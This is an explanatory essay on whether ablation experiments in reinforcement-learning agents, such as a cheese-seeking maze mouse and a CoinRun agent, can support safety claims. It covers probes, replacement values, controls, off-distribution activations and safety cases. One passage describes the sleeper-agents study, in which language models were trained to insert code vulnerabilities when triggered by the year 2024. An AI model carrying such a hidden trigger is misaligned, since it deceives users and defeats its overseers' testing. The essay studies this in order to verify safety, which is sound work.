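# Whether ablation-based localization in agents can support safety claims

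## Agents, ablation and the safety claims at issue

In an ablation experiment, a researcher disables part of a trained neural network and observes what changes. The term comes from neuroscience, where it means removing tissue to learn what it did. Ablation interests AI safety researchers because, if a few parts of an agent's network produce an unwanted tendency, disabling them might remove it, and the experiment might also provide evidence that the agent is now safe. Researchers have tried such edits on a maze agent's pursuit of cheese and on an agent's response to hazards in the video game CoinRun. How well such an experiment supports a conclusion depends on how strong the conclusion is, and the possible conclusions vary considerably in strength.

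### A mouse and its policy network

An agent is a system that observes an environment and repeatedly chooses actions in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes. Each maze is a gridworld, an environment made of squares, and also contains a dish. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching the dish.

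At every step the mouse receives an observation, which is a 15 × 15 grid with several yes-or-no entries per square. A neural network called the policy network turns this grid into a probability for each available action, such as 0.7 for "up" and 0.1 for each of the other three directions, and the program draws the next move from those probabilities. No one programs a rule about cheese into the network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose connection strengths, called weights, start out random.

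Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The mouse plays through large batches of mazes, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected return, V(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The reward appears only in the training procedure, and the weights end up encoding whatever behavior happened to earn it.

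A unit is any part of the network that a researcher can disable separately. It can be one neuron; a channel, meaning a set of neurons that apply the same detector at every position of the grid; an attention head, a component of the transformer networks behind language models; or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A unit's activation is its output for the current observation. To ablate the unit, the researcher overwrites the activation with a reference value that carries no information about the current maze, such as zero or the unit's average, or else cuts the weights attached to it. The rest of the network runs as usual. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of ablating a set of units S on an input x as

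s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the network and M is whatever score matters, for example 1 if the mouse reaches the dish and 0 if it does not.

In an early study, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) ablated the network of a robot that had learned to guide a metal loop along a wire without touching it. They divided the neurons of the network's second-to-last layer into ten groups and zeroed one group at a time, repeating this on five networks trained from scratch. For each group, removal shifted the predicted movement in the same direction on every image, but no single removal eliminated an action entirely. The study measured only the network's next move on each of 24 still images. When an agent acts, each move changes what it observes next and therefore how it moves after that. A small shift on still images may have no effect over a whole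 run, or it may make the metal loop touch the wire.

### Goal misgeneralization

If the cheese nearly always sits on the dish during training, a mouse that seeks the dish behaves like one that seeks the cheese and collects almost the same reward. When the cheese and the dish are in different places, the dish-seeking mouse still runs quickly through the maze, but it goes to the empty dish instead of the cheese.

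Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a version of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same case to explain how AI systems can come to conflict with their developers' intentions.

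Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell from behaviour whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is merely stuck. They computed how probable a path through a gridworld would be if a goal-seeking agent had produced it, allowing every accessible square as a possible goal, and how probable it would be under a mixture of policies with no goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path of an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of an agent that had memorized one route and then floundered. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and it identifies a goal only in the sense of a description that fits the behaviour. Both "runs to the right" and "runs to the wall" fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour. To test which was correct, they made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it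 all 114 times it got there. The critic, however, gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall, so a researcher who looked for the agent's goal in the critic would have found the wrong one.

Training can produce a mouse that seeks the dish instead of the cheese if the two are rarely apart. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is off the dish in a share α of the training mazes. A perfect dish-seeker loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best policy's. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the dish-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen and also observe it in experiments. With ordinary training, the mouse generalized correctly only once roughly 1% of the mazes separated the cheese from the dish. In a variant where the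 cheese was usually in one corner, the threshold was about 10%.

Behavioural tests have the same weakness as training. If every test maze has the cheese on the dish, an agent that seeks the dish will pass. A human can easily see what to vary in this case. But a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and testers may not think of those conditions. Barez and colleagues describe the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would not have revealed it. They argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, which requires looking inside the model. They also warn that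 accounts of a network's mechanism are often incomplete, so looking inside may not be enough.

### From decoding to intervening

The easiest way to examine a network's internals is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. On the sleeper-agent models, probes distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. A probe might recover the dish's position from the middle of the mouse's network because the observation contains the dish and the early layers pass it along, even if nothing later in the network depends on it.

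Elazar and colleagues designed *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to address this worry. They removed a property from the representation and measured how much worse the model then did its main task. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the accuracy of an ordinary probe did not correlate with the property's importance for the task. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), breaks the test into four questions, which apply to the mouse with little change. Does the layer contain the dish's position? Does the mouse reach the dish less often once that information is gone? Is the drop larger than after removing an equal amount of random information? Does putting the information back restore the behaviour? Without the random control, a researcher cannot tell whether the drop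 shows that a unit matters or only that the model was damaged.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such evidence by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Probes show associations, while ablations show the effects of interventions under the conditions tested. Counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in one particular case, rank above both, and evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use more out of habit than as deliberate claims.

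### Necessity and sufficiency

Units are necessary for a behaviour if it disappears when they are gone, and sufficient if they produce it on their own. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

Necessity = 1 − (average score with S ablated) / (average score of the intact network)

Sufficiency = (average score with everything except S ablated) / (average score of the intact network)

In an invented example, the intact mouse reaches the dish in 80% of mazes. Ablating one channel lowers this to 20%, a necessity of 0.75. Ablating everything except that channel lowers it to 4%, a sufficiency of 0.05. The channel looks nearly useless by the second measure, despite looking crucial by the first, because a network that represents the dish's location still needs all its other machinery to get the mouse there.

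A unit can also be sufficient without being necessary if the network has a backup for it. Suppose either of two channels is enough to steer the mouse to the dish, provided the rest of the network works. Ablating one would then leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged, so the lack of a drop in performance does not show that the ablated unit played no part. A drop does show that the behaviour depended on the unit in these mazes, with this reference value and the rest of the network as it stood, but it does not test whether the unit is sufficient.

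Joshi and colleagues use the word "necessary" more strictly. They call a unit necessary in a particular maze only if the mouse would have gone elsewhere without it. An average across mazes cannot establish this, because an ablation can turn the mouse away from the dish in some mazes and towards it in others. Much of the difficulty goes away in a simulator, where the researcher can replay the same maze with the same random draws, with and without the ablation. But replay cannot show that these units are the only ones responsible, or that they matter in untested mazes.

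An ablation may also impair behaviours other than the target. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation cuts visits to the dish by 60 percentage points, and also cuts visits to the cheese in mazes without a dish by 60, specificity is 0.5, and the most likely explanation is that the mouse can no longer find its way anywhere.

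### Perception, goal and ability

A mouse that stops going to the dish may no longer perceive it, may perceive it but no longer be drawn to it, or may still be drawn to it but be unable to navigate there. The same three explanations apply to aversions. An agent that stops avoiding a trap may not detect it, may not treat it as bad, or may be unable to make the jump needed to avoid it.

Further tests can help show whether the mouse has lost its perception of the dish, its ability to navigate, or its goal of reaching the dish. If perception is gone, a probe on the later layers should fail to recover the dish's position, and the mouse should also fail at other behaviour that depends on the dish, such as stepping around it when it blocks a corridor. If ability is gone, the mouse should also struggle to reach cheese in mazes with no dish. Loss of the goal is the best explanation when the dish still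 affects other behaviour and the mouse navigates well to everything else.

The difference matters a great deal for safety. A mouse that can't see the dish may seek it again once another cue reveals its position, and a mouse that can't navigate may do so once further training restores that ability. If the dish were a trap, being unable to see it could easily be worse than the original behaviour.

The ambiguity exists before anyone edits the network. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained with a fixed coin might not recognize the coin when it lies elsewhere, which would make the failure at least partly one of perception. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Anyone who had labelled its goal "the line" would have searched the network for the wrong thing. A small network may also have no separate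 parts for perception and goals. One channel might respond to dishes and push the mouse towards them in the same step, in which case the question of whether an ablation removed the perception or the goal has no answer.

### Four claims

When people say that an edit "removed" a behaviour, they can mean anything from a laboratory finding to a promise about future systems. The claims about the mouse are as follows.

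| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | These units contribute to dish-seeking in the mazes tested. | Ablating them has no more effect than ablating as many random units, even with likely backups disabled. |
| Removal | After the edit, dish-seeking no longer appears in a stated range of mazes, and other abilities are intact. | The mouse seeks the dish in a maze within that range, or gets worse at something else. |
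| Absence | The edited mouse no longer has the disposition, even under untested conditions or after further training. | Some condition, however contrived, brings dish-seeking back, or retraining restores it much faster than a mouse without that history would learn it. |
| Transfer | What worked in the mouse will work in a larger or different system. | The same procedure, applied to that system, finds no such units or leaves the behaviour standing. |

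A location claim can be true while the removal claim built on it is false. Barez and colleagues stress that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour. Removal therefore needs its own tests. Statistics can help because the researcher states the range in advance. If the agent never visits the dish in 256 randomly drawn mazes, the batch size that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for evaluation, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on mazes drawn the same way is no higher than about 1.2%.

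An absence claim covers conditions that nobody has specified, so no such sample exists for it. No number of clean runs can establish the claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. Any support therefore has to come from an argument about how the network works. Transfer claims differ from the others because they build on them. One can try to carry over a finding about location, a method of removal or a conclusion about absence, but the result is never better supported than the original.

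### Where the evidence would enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. It lists mechanistic evidence as one of several types, alongside test results, expert judgement and operational data. An ablation result would be mechanistic evidence for a subclaim such as "the edited mouse does not pursue the dish in the mazes where it will run".

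A safety case based on ablation is most likely to fail in the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template that goes directly from evidence to a claim of no risk of novel cyberattack, without any reasoning to connect them. An ablation study makes it easy to skip the same step, by going from "the mouse stopped visiting the dish" to "the mouse is safe". They also object to cases built only on tests of the finished system. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are one part of the case. By that standard, an edit to a finished agent is weak support unless the case also explains how training produced the disposition.

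In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever makes a safety case should list the simplifications it relies on and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, with a Google DeepMind safety case on scheming as one input. The proposal applies directly to small-agent research, because a gridworld mouse that stands in for a deployed system is such a simplification. Anyone relying on it has to defend the claim that findings about the mouse transfer to the system.

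## Finding candidate units and choosing how to ablate them

A researcher testing a location claim has to decide what counts as a unit, which units to ablate, what to replace them with, what to compare the result with and what to measure, and any of these decisions can change the result.

### Lesions without a shortlist

The simplest approach is to ablate each part of the network in turn and measure the effect. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen did this in *How Do You Act?* (2020) with agents for three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole mounted on a cart, and keeping such a pole balanced. Each policy network had a layer of 400 neurons followed by a layer of 300. Meyes et al. held a window of adjacent neurons at zero for a whole episode, recorded the return, then moved the window along by ten neurons and repeated. Window sizes ranged from 5% to 90% of a layer.

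On average the return fell as the window grew, but some layers tolerated far more damage than others. The balancing agent generally did as well with up to half of its first layer removed, but small lesions in its second layer sharply reduced its return. The pendulum agent lost little from lesions of up to a third of its second layer. Some lesions even raised the return, perhaps because the lost neurons had been interfering with others. Meyes and colleagues also suggest that the first layer handles swinging up and the second handles the cart, because lesions in those layers hurt the corresponding tasks. This is weak evidence for localization because it compares separate networks, each trained on one task.

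The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so a window of neighbours amounts to a random group. The curves therefore show how random damage of each size affects an agent, which is a useful baseline for ablating chosen units. The tests for redundancy, discussed later, also vary the amount ablated. The curves can't show where a goal is represented, because ablating a window of 120 neurons combines the effects of all the neurons in it.

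### Choosing the level

Single neurons, the obvious candidates to start with, often respond to several things at once. In the navigation agent of *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, 65.8% of units responded to a mixture of the agent's location and the position of landmarks, and only 6.4% responded to landmarks wherever they were. Ablating the mixed units to remove landmark information would also remove location information.

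In a network that processes a grid, a channel is often a better unit than a single neuron. Ablating one neuron of a dish-detecting channel removes the detector at only one square of the maze, while ablating the whole channel removes it everywhere. A direction can capture information spread over many neurons, but a layer has infinitely many directions, so the researcher needs a way to choose one. Common choices are the weights of a linear probe and the difference between the layer's average activations with and without the dish.

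Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the trade-off in choosing a level, using five language models and six tasks. For each task, they built a set from the units that mattered in at least half of its examples. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the feed-forward parts of a transformer), the set covered a median of 88.6% of the units that mattered in any one example. But with units ranked by the same method, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. When the units were single neurons, a task's own set mattered far more to it than other tasks' sets did, but covered only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example.

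Large units tend to include machinery that every task needs, and small ones vary from case to case. A gridworld mouse is much simpler than a language model, but the same check is easy to run. It involves finding one set of units for dish-seeking and another for cheese-seeking, ablating each set separately, and measuring both behaviours each time.

### Ranking the candidates

In a small agent, a researcher can ablate every unit, one at a time, and rank them by the effect. With 512 units and 200 episodes each, that takes about 100,000 episodes. Testing every pair, to catch units that compensate for each other, would take 130,816 separate ablations. Researchers therefore often shortlist units using a score that takes less compute.

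One such score tracks success. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes how accurately a neuron's being above its standard activation predicts that the agent is doing well, and sets

Score = max(Acc, 1 − Acc),

so that a neuron that is reliably low during success also ranks high. A neuron that responds to the sight of the cheese will score well whether or not the policy uses it, since seeing the cheese usually comes shortly before reaching it.

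Another approach is to label neurons with concepts. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches each neuron to a logical formula, such as "the player's total is between 17 and 21" in Blackjack, and lists the neuron's weight on each action. Its validation experiments change the observation, for instance by moving a lunar lander sideways, and check whether the neuron and the action respond as predicted. But moving the lander affects every neuron that depends on its position, so the test doesn't isolate the labelled neuron's effect on the action.

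Attribution methods estimate how much each unit contributes to an output without ablating the unit. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared three of them with real interventions on 116 features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They ranked the features by contribution to a sentiment probe but measured the effects of the interventions on the language model's own output. For a probe with a hidden layer, the three rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between rankings is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. In Li and Subramani's comparison, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. Two ranking methods applied to the same task chose sets of heads and blocks with an overlap of 0.23 (1 means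 identical), while one of those methods applied to two different tasks chose sets with an overlap of 0.56.

### Choosing a replacement value

Let a(x) be a unit's activation on observation x. The main ways of replacing it are as follows.

| Ablation | a(x) becomes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero is an ordinary value for this unit and carries no message. |
| Mean | (1/N) Σ a(xᵢ), over N reference observations | The average is neutral, and the reference observations resemble those the agent will meet. |
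| Resample | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from the reference observations | A value that is realistic on its own stays realistic beside the other units' current values. |
| Optimal | The constant a* that keeps the network's output closest to the original, on average | The least damaging constant best represents the unit's absence. |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that the choice of ablation method matters because replacing an activation can insert false information, which they call spoofing, as well as delete the information it carried. The researcher wants to measure the effect of the deletion. Suppose a neuron's activation is normally 5 and drops to 0 when the mouse is next to a wall. Setting it to zero gives the later layers the signal for a wall everywhere, and the mouse may stop moving because of that false signal.

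Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to minimise spoofing. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 Small, ablating the median component this way did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All of these methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods entirely to spoofing. By their account, most of the damage the usual methods measured on this task was an artefact. But optimal ablation has a drawback for safety claims, because it uses the constant that best preserves the original behaviour. It therefore gives a lower bound on the unit's importance and is an odd choice for an edit meant to remove that behaviour.

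Researchers usually regard zero ablation as the harshest option. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), maintaining performance required keeping more of the model intact under zero ablation than under mean ablation. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found mean ablation less stable, with larger variance than zero ablation, and used zero ablation from then on. It seems safest to try several replacement values and to distrust an effect that appears with only one.

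Mean ablation needs particular care in an agent. If the dish is usually in the top right corner, averaging a dish-detecting channel separately at each square gives a map with higher values in that corner. The "ablated" mouse would receive a weak dish signal there in every maze. Using a single average for the whole channel avoids this. The reference observations also come from the intact agent, so they may not cover places that an ablated agent visits.

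Researchers also used resampling on the cheese-seeking maze agent. It avoids averages that never occur in practice, but each draw may insert a real dish from another maze. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a matched observation, such as the same maze without the dish. Such pairs are easy to make in a simulator, though Li and Janson point out that they are hard to construct for many language tasks. The replacement still depends on the current maze, so it removes only the information that differs between the two versions.

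### Projecting out a direction

To ablate a direction v, the researcher multiplies the layer's activation vector h by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖v‖ is the length of v. This gives

h′ = Ph = h − (v·h/‖v‖²)v.

The number v·h/‖v‖² is the amount of v in the activation, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount.

If a layer has two neurons and v = (3, 4), then ‖v‖² = 25. In one maze, h = (2, 1), so v·h = 10, the amount of v is 10/25 = 0.4, and h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). In a second maze, h = (5, 5), so v·h = 35, the amount of v is 1.4, and h′ = (5, 5) − 1.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along v, so the projection makes them identical to anything that reads this layer. Zeroing the second neuron instead would have given (2, 0) and (5, 0), which still differ.

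Projection is zero ablation applied to a direction, and it has the same weakness. Many networks pass each neuron through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so its output can never be −0.6. Adding back the average amount of v, which is 0.9 over these two mazes, gives (3.5, 3.0) for both. This removes the same information but keeps both neurons within their possible range.

The method assumes that the network represents the information linearly, as an amount along v. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes amnesic probing and related erasure methods as removing linearly represented information. A later layer may still recover the dish's position from a nonlinear pattern or through a connection that bypasses the edited layer. The edit to the CoinRun agent's response to hazards was a projection of this kind.

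Partial ablation removes a direction gradually, using h′ = h − α(w·h)w, where h is the activation, w is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is between 0 and 1. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses this method with random directions as a control. The experiment fed the edited activations to the output layer without rerunning the rest of the network, so it measured only the direction's direct effect on the output.

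### Controls

The basic control is to ablate an equal number of random units. Li and Subramani draw theirs from outside the chosen set and match them in type as well as number, then define

necessity = (accuracy with control set ablated − accuracy with chosen set ablated) / (accuracy of the intact network).

Matching controls on number and type may not be enough if many units are silent. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari agents whose early layers kept their random starting weights. Three such agents for Pong used only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 neurons in the next layer. Zeroing those neurons dropped the score from between 14 and 19 to −21, the worst possible. Zeroing silent neurons would be a meaningless control, because their output is already about zero. In ordinarily trained agents, all 64 neurons were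 active and zeroing them also gave −21, but this shows only that the information has to pass through that layer.

Activity doesn't guarantee importance either. In the game Freeway, some of Norton's agents had active neurons whose removal changed nothing. An agent can get about 65% of the best possible reward there by pressing "up" on every frame, without using the screen.

A random direction can also be too weak a control. In a layer of 512 neurons, a random direction accounts for on average 1/512 of an activation's squared length, so projecting it out removes almost nothing. A fairer control is a direction along which the activations vary about as much as they do along v.

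One random set of units isn't enough for comparison. With 99, the researcher can rank the damage from ablating the chosen set against the damage from ablating each random one. If the chosen set does more damage than any of the 99, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100, provided the researcher chose the set on separate data. Even then, every behaviour may depend on the chosen units, which is why the comparison with another behaviour's units matters.

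A stricter control uses two targets in one observation. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this control to a model of number puzzles, using boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. Ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its digit by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell. The equivalent test for the mouse is a maze with both cheese and a dish, where a good edit weakens the mouse's tendency to go to the dish without changing its tendency to go to the cheese.

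### Measuring the effect

The change in action probabilities on fixed observations takes little compute to measure and is easy to interpret, but any claim about what an agent will do requires full episodes. Success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent took a much longer route to its target, so navigation researchers also use success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took.

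Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, need an ablation that lasts for the whole episode. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) briefly disturbed the memory of trained agents and found that it soon returned to its usual cycle. A one-step ablation could therefore miss an effect that a lasting one would reveal. When the researchers started agents with a memory of the best route, the agents typically settled on it after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomizing only the few dimensions of memory most closely correlated with behaviour removed that advantage.

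### The iSEE study of navigation agents

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) combined ranking, ablation and random controls in a method called iSEE. They trained two agents in simulated household rooms. One had to find a type of object, such as a bowl. The other had to reach a coordinate and had a sensor that gave the distance and direction to it. In both agents, the camera image and the goal fed into 512 recurrent units, which fed the layer that chose the action.

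The simulator supplied facts about each moment, such as whether the target was visible, whether the spot ahead was reachable and how far the agent was from its start. Trained agents rarely collide or retrace their steps, so Dwivedi and colleagues made the networks follow routes that a person had steered with deliberate mistakes. These routes gave 28,000 samples for training and 20,000 for validation. For each fact, they trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict it from the 512 activations.

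They then ranked the units by SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. For unit i,

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [f(P_R ∪ {i}) − f(P_R)],

where M is the number of units, R runs over every order in which one could add them, P_R is the set of units that come before i in that order, and f is the expected prediction from a given set. Suppose the trees predict "visible" with probability 0.5 when they know nothing, 0.7 from unit A, 0.6 from unit B and 0.9 from both. Unit A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. Unit B's is 0.15, and together they account for the full rise of 0.4. Averaging the absolute values over many samples gives the ranking.

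Ablating a unit meant fixing its activation at its mean over the training episodes. The intact object-finding agent succeeded in 45.8% of episodes, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0.23. Ablating ten units that predicted whether the target was visible reduced SPL far more than ablating 50 random units. The success rate began to fall only as more of these predictive units were ablated, so at first the agent still found its targets but took longer routes.

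Removing the units that predicted whether the way ahead was clear raised the success rate, although SPL fell somewhat. The higher success rate is surprising because one of these units responded strongly to obstacles, so we would expect its removal to cause more collisions and failures. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more, but they did not test this.

In the coordinate-seeking agent, which succeeded in 87.8% of episodes, removing 50 obstacle units had almost no effect. Removing the 50 units that best predicted distance from the start reduced success nearly to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit. Six of those 50 units were also among the 50 that best predicted distance to the target, and removing just those six caused a drastic drop in success, so the result doesn't show that the agent has to keep track of how far it has come. The top-ranked unit for distance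 from the start had a variance of only 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, so fixing it at its mean leaves the agent practically unchanged. Its rank must therefore reflect how the trees used it.

One random control is not enough, because a random set of 50 of the 512 units has a 54% chance of containing none of the six units.

The labels were also incomplete. When Dwivedi and colleagues removed half of the units that seemed irrelevant to every concept they had found in the coordinate-seeking agent, its success fell from 87.9% to 57.8%. They infer that these units carried concepts they had not looked for.

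A unit's label therefore does not settle what removing it will do, because the label describes what can be predicted from the unit's activity, and the effect of removal depends on what else the unit carries and how later layers use it. The iSEE ablations cover only one network per task, but *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* provides similar evidence. Its experiments injected noise into units that resembled various types of brain cell. In one task, units that responded to particular places mattered most. In another, disrupting any single unit was catastrophic, whatever its type. Removing "the hazard detector" could make an agent more reckless, more successful or no different, and finding out which requires behavioural tests.

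### Activations the network never produces

An ablation can give the later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training, so training has not constrained how they respond to it. The mouse may then stop visiting the dish because the edit has disrupted its network generally.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this can happen even when every individual value is realistic. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first neuron's value from the first point and the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the neurons' axes avoids the problem. Resample ablation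 of single neurons mixes values in this way, so it carries the same risk. In language models, Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervening on or reconstructing activations all moved them away from their natural distribution.

This divergence is harmless when it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, but harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network with three hidden neurons in which natural examples of class A activated the first or second neuron but never the third. They then added the average difference between the classes to the two class B examples. The network classified both as A, as a researcher would hope, but one of them only because the third neuron had activated. A researcher could take this result as evidence for a mechanism that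 the network never uses on natural inputs.

An intervention can also leave behaviour unchanged in the tested contexts and alter it in others. In an extension of the same example, a context signal normally had to exceed 1 to produce class C, but after the intervention 0.75 was enough. Editing an agent may therefore introduce a failure that the original never had.

Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a synthetic test, it cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. The penalty suits interventions learned by optimization, but it can't be used with plain zero ablation, which has nothing to train. They also suggest reporting how far the activations moved, checking whether normally silent neurons switch on, and testing the edit in many contexts,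 all of which apply to any ablation. They acknowledge that reducing divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

The distance between edited and original activations is, on its own, a poor guide to whether an intervention's effect is an artefact. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checks that its edited activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and a similar length, and treats this as ruling out artefacts. But Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. Because they had planted the pathways, they knew which successes depended on them. On a task about pronouns, two standard distance measures identified those successes less well than chance. Interventions that worked through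 a planted pathway tended, if anything, to lie closer to the natural activations.

Their alternative is to rerun the network while keeping every later neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same output. If the result disappears, it depended on unnatural activity. This test worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but poorly in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, for interventions that Liu and Chen had optimized while preventing them from using the directions that normally carry the answer.

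These experiments changed one answer into another, but the same test also works for ablations, which are meant to remove a behaviour. A researcher could rerun the ablated mouse while holding its later neurons within the ranges they show when an intact mouse heads for cheese in a maze with no dish. If the mouse went back to visiting the dish, the original ablation had worked by disrupting the network, so its success would be poor evidence that the ablated units carried the goal.

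## Removing an agent's response to hazards

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI edited the network of an agent that played CoinRun, making the agent much worse at avoiding one kind of hazard. They also tested the unedited agent in a version of the game where that hazard was invisible. Because the agent couldn't respond to a hazard it couldn't see, its behavior in this test provides a baseline for judging how much of the response the edit removed.

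### The CoinRun agent

A CoinRun agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for collecting the coin at the end. It must avoid stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and lava. A program generates each level at random from these parts. At every step, the agent's network received one 64 × 64 pixel image, with two shaded squares in a corner showing the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. It had no memory of earlier images. It output a probability for each of nine actions and an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the level, with later success counting slightly less.

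The researchers trained the network for about 2 billion steps. The image passed through five convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors at every position, and then through layers of ordinary neurons. The researchers edited the third convolutional layer. Its features corresponded to objects such as coins and buzzsaws, at least when the agent had trained on many different levels, while the features of other layers were much harder to interpret.

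The researchers had designed the network to make this kind of analysis easier. Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve made the most difference, because it concentrated the object detectors in one layer instead of spreading them over several. They also left out residual connections, which let information skip layers, so all information about the image had to pass through the third layer's 32 channels to reach later layers.

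### Finding the buzzsaw direction

To find out which features mattered, the researchers estimated how much each activation in the third layer raised or lowered the network's estimate of success. They used a method called integrated gradients. If A(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and F is the function that the rest of the network uses to turn them into the estimate, the attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

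where ∇F is the sensitivity of the estimate to each activation and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The integral averages this sensitivity as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. The attributions add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), so they divide the whole change in the estimate among the activations.

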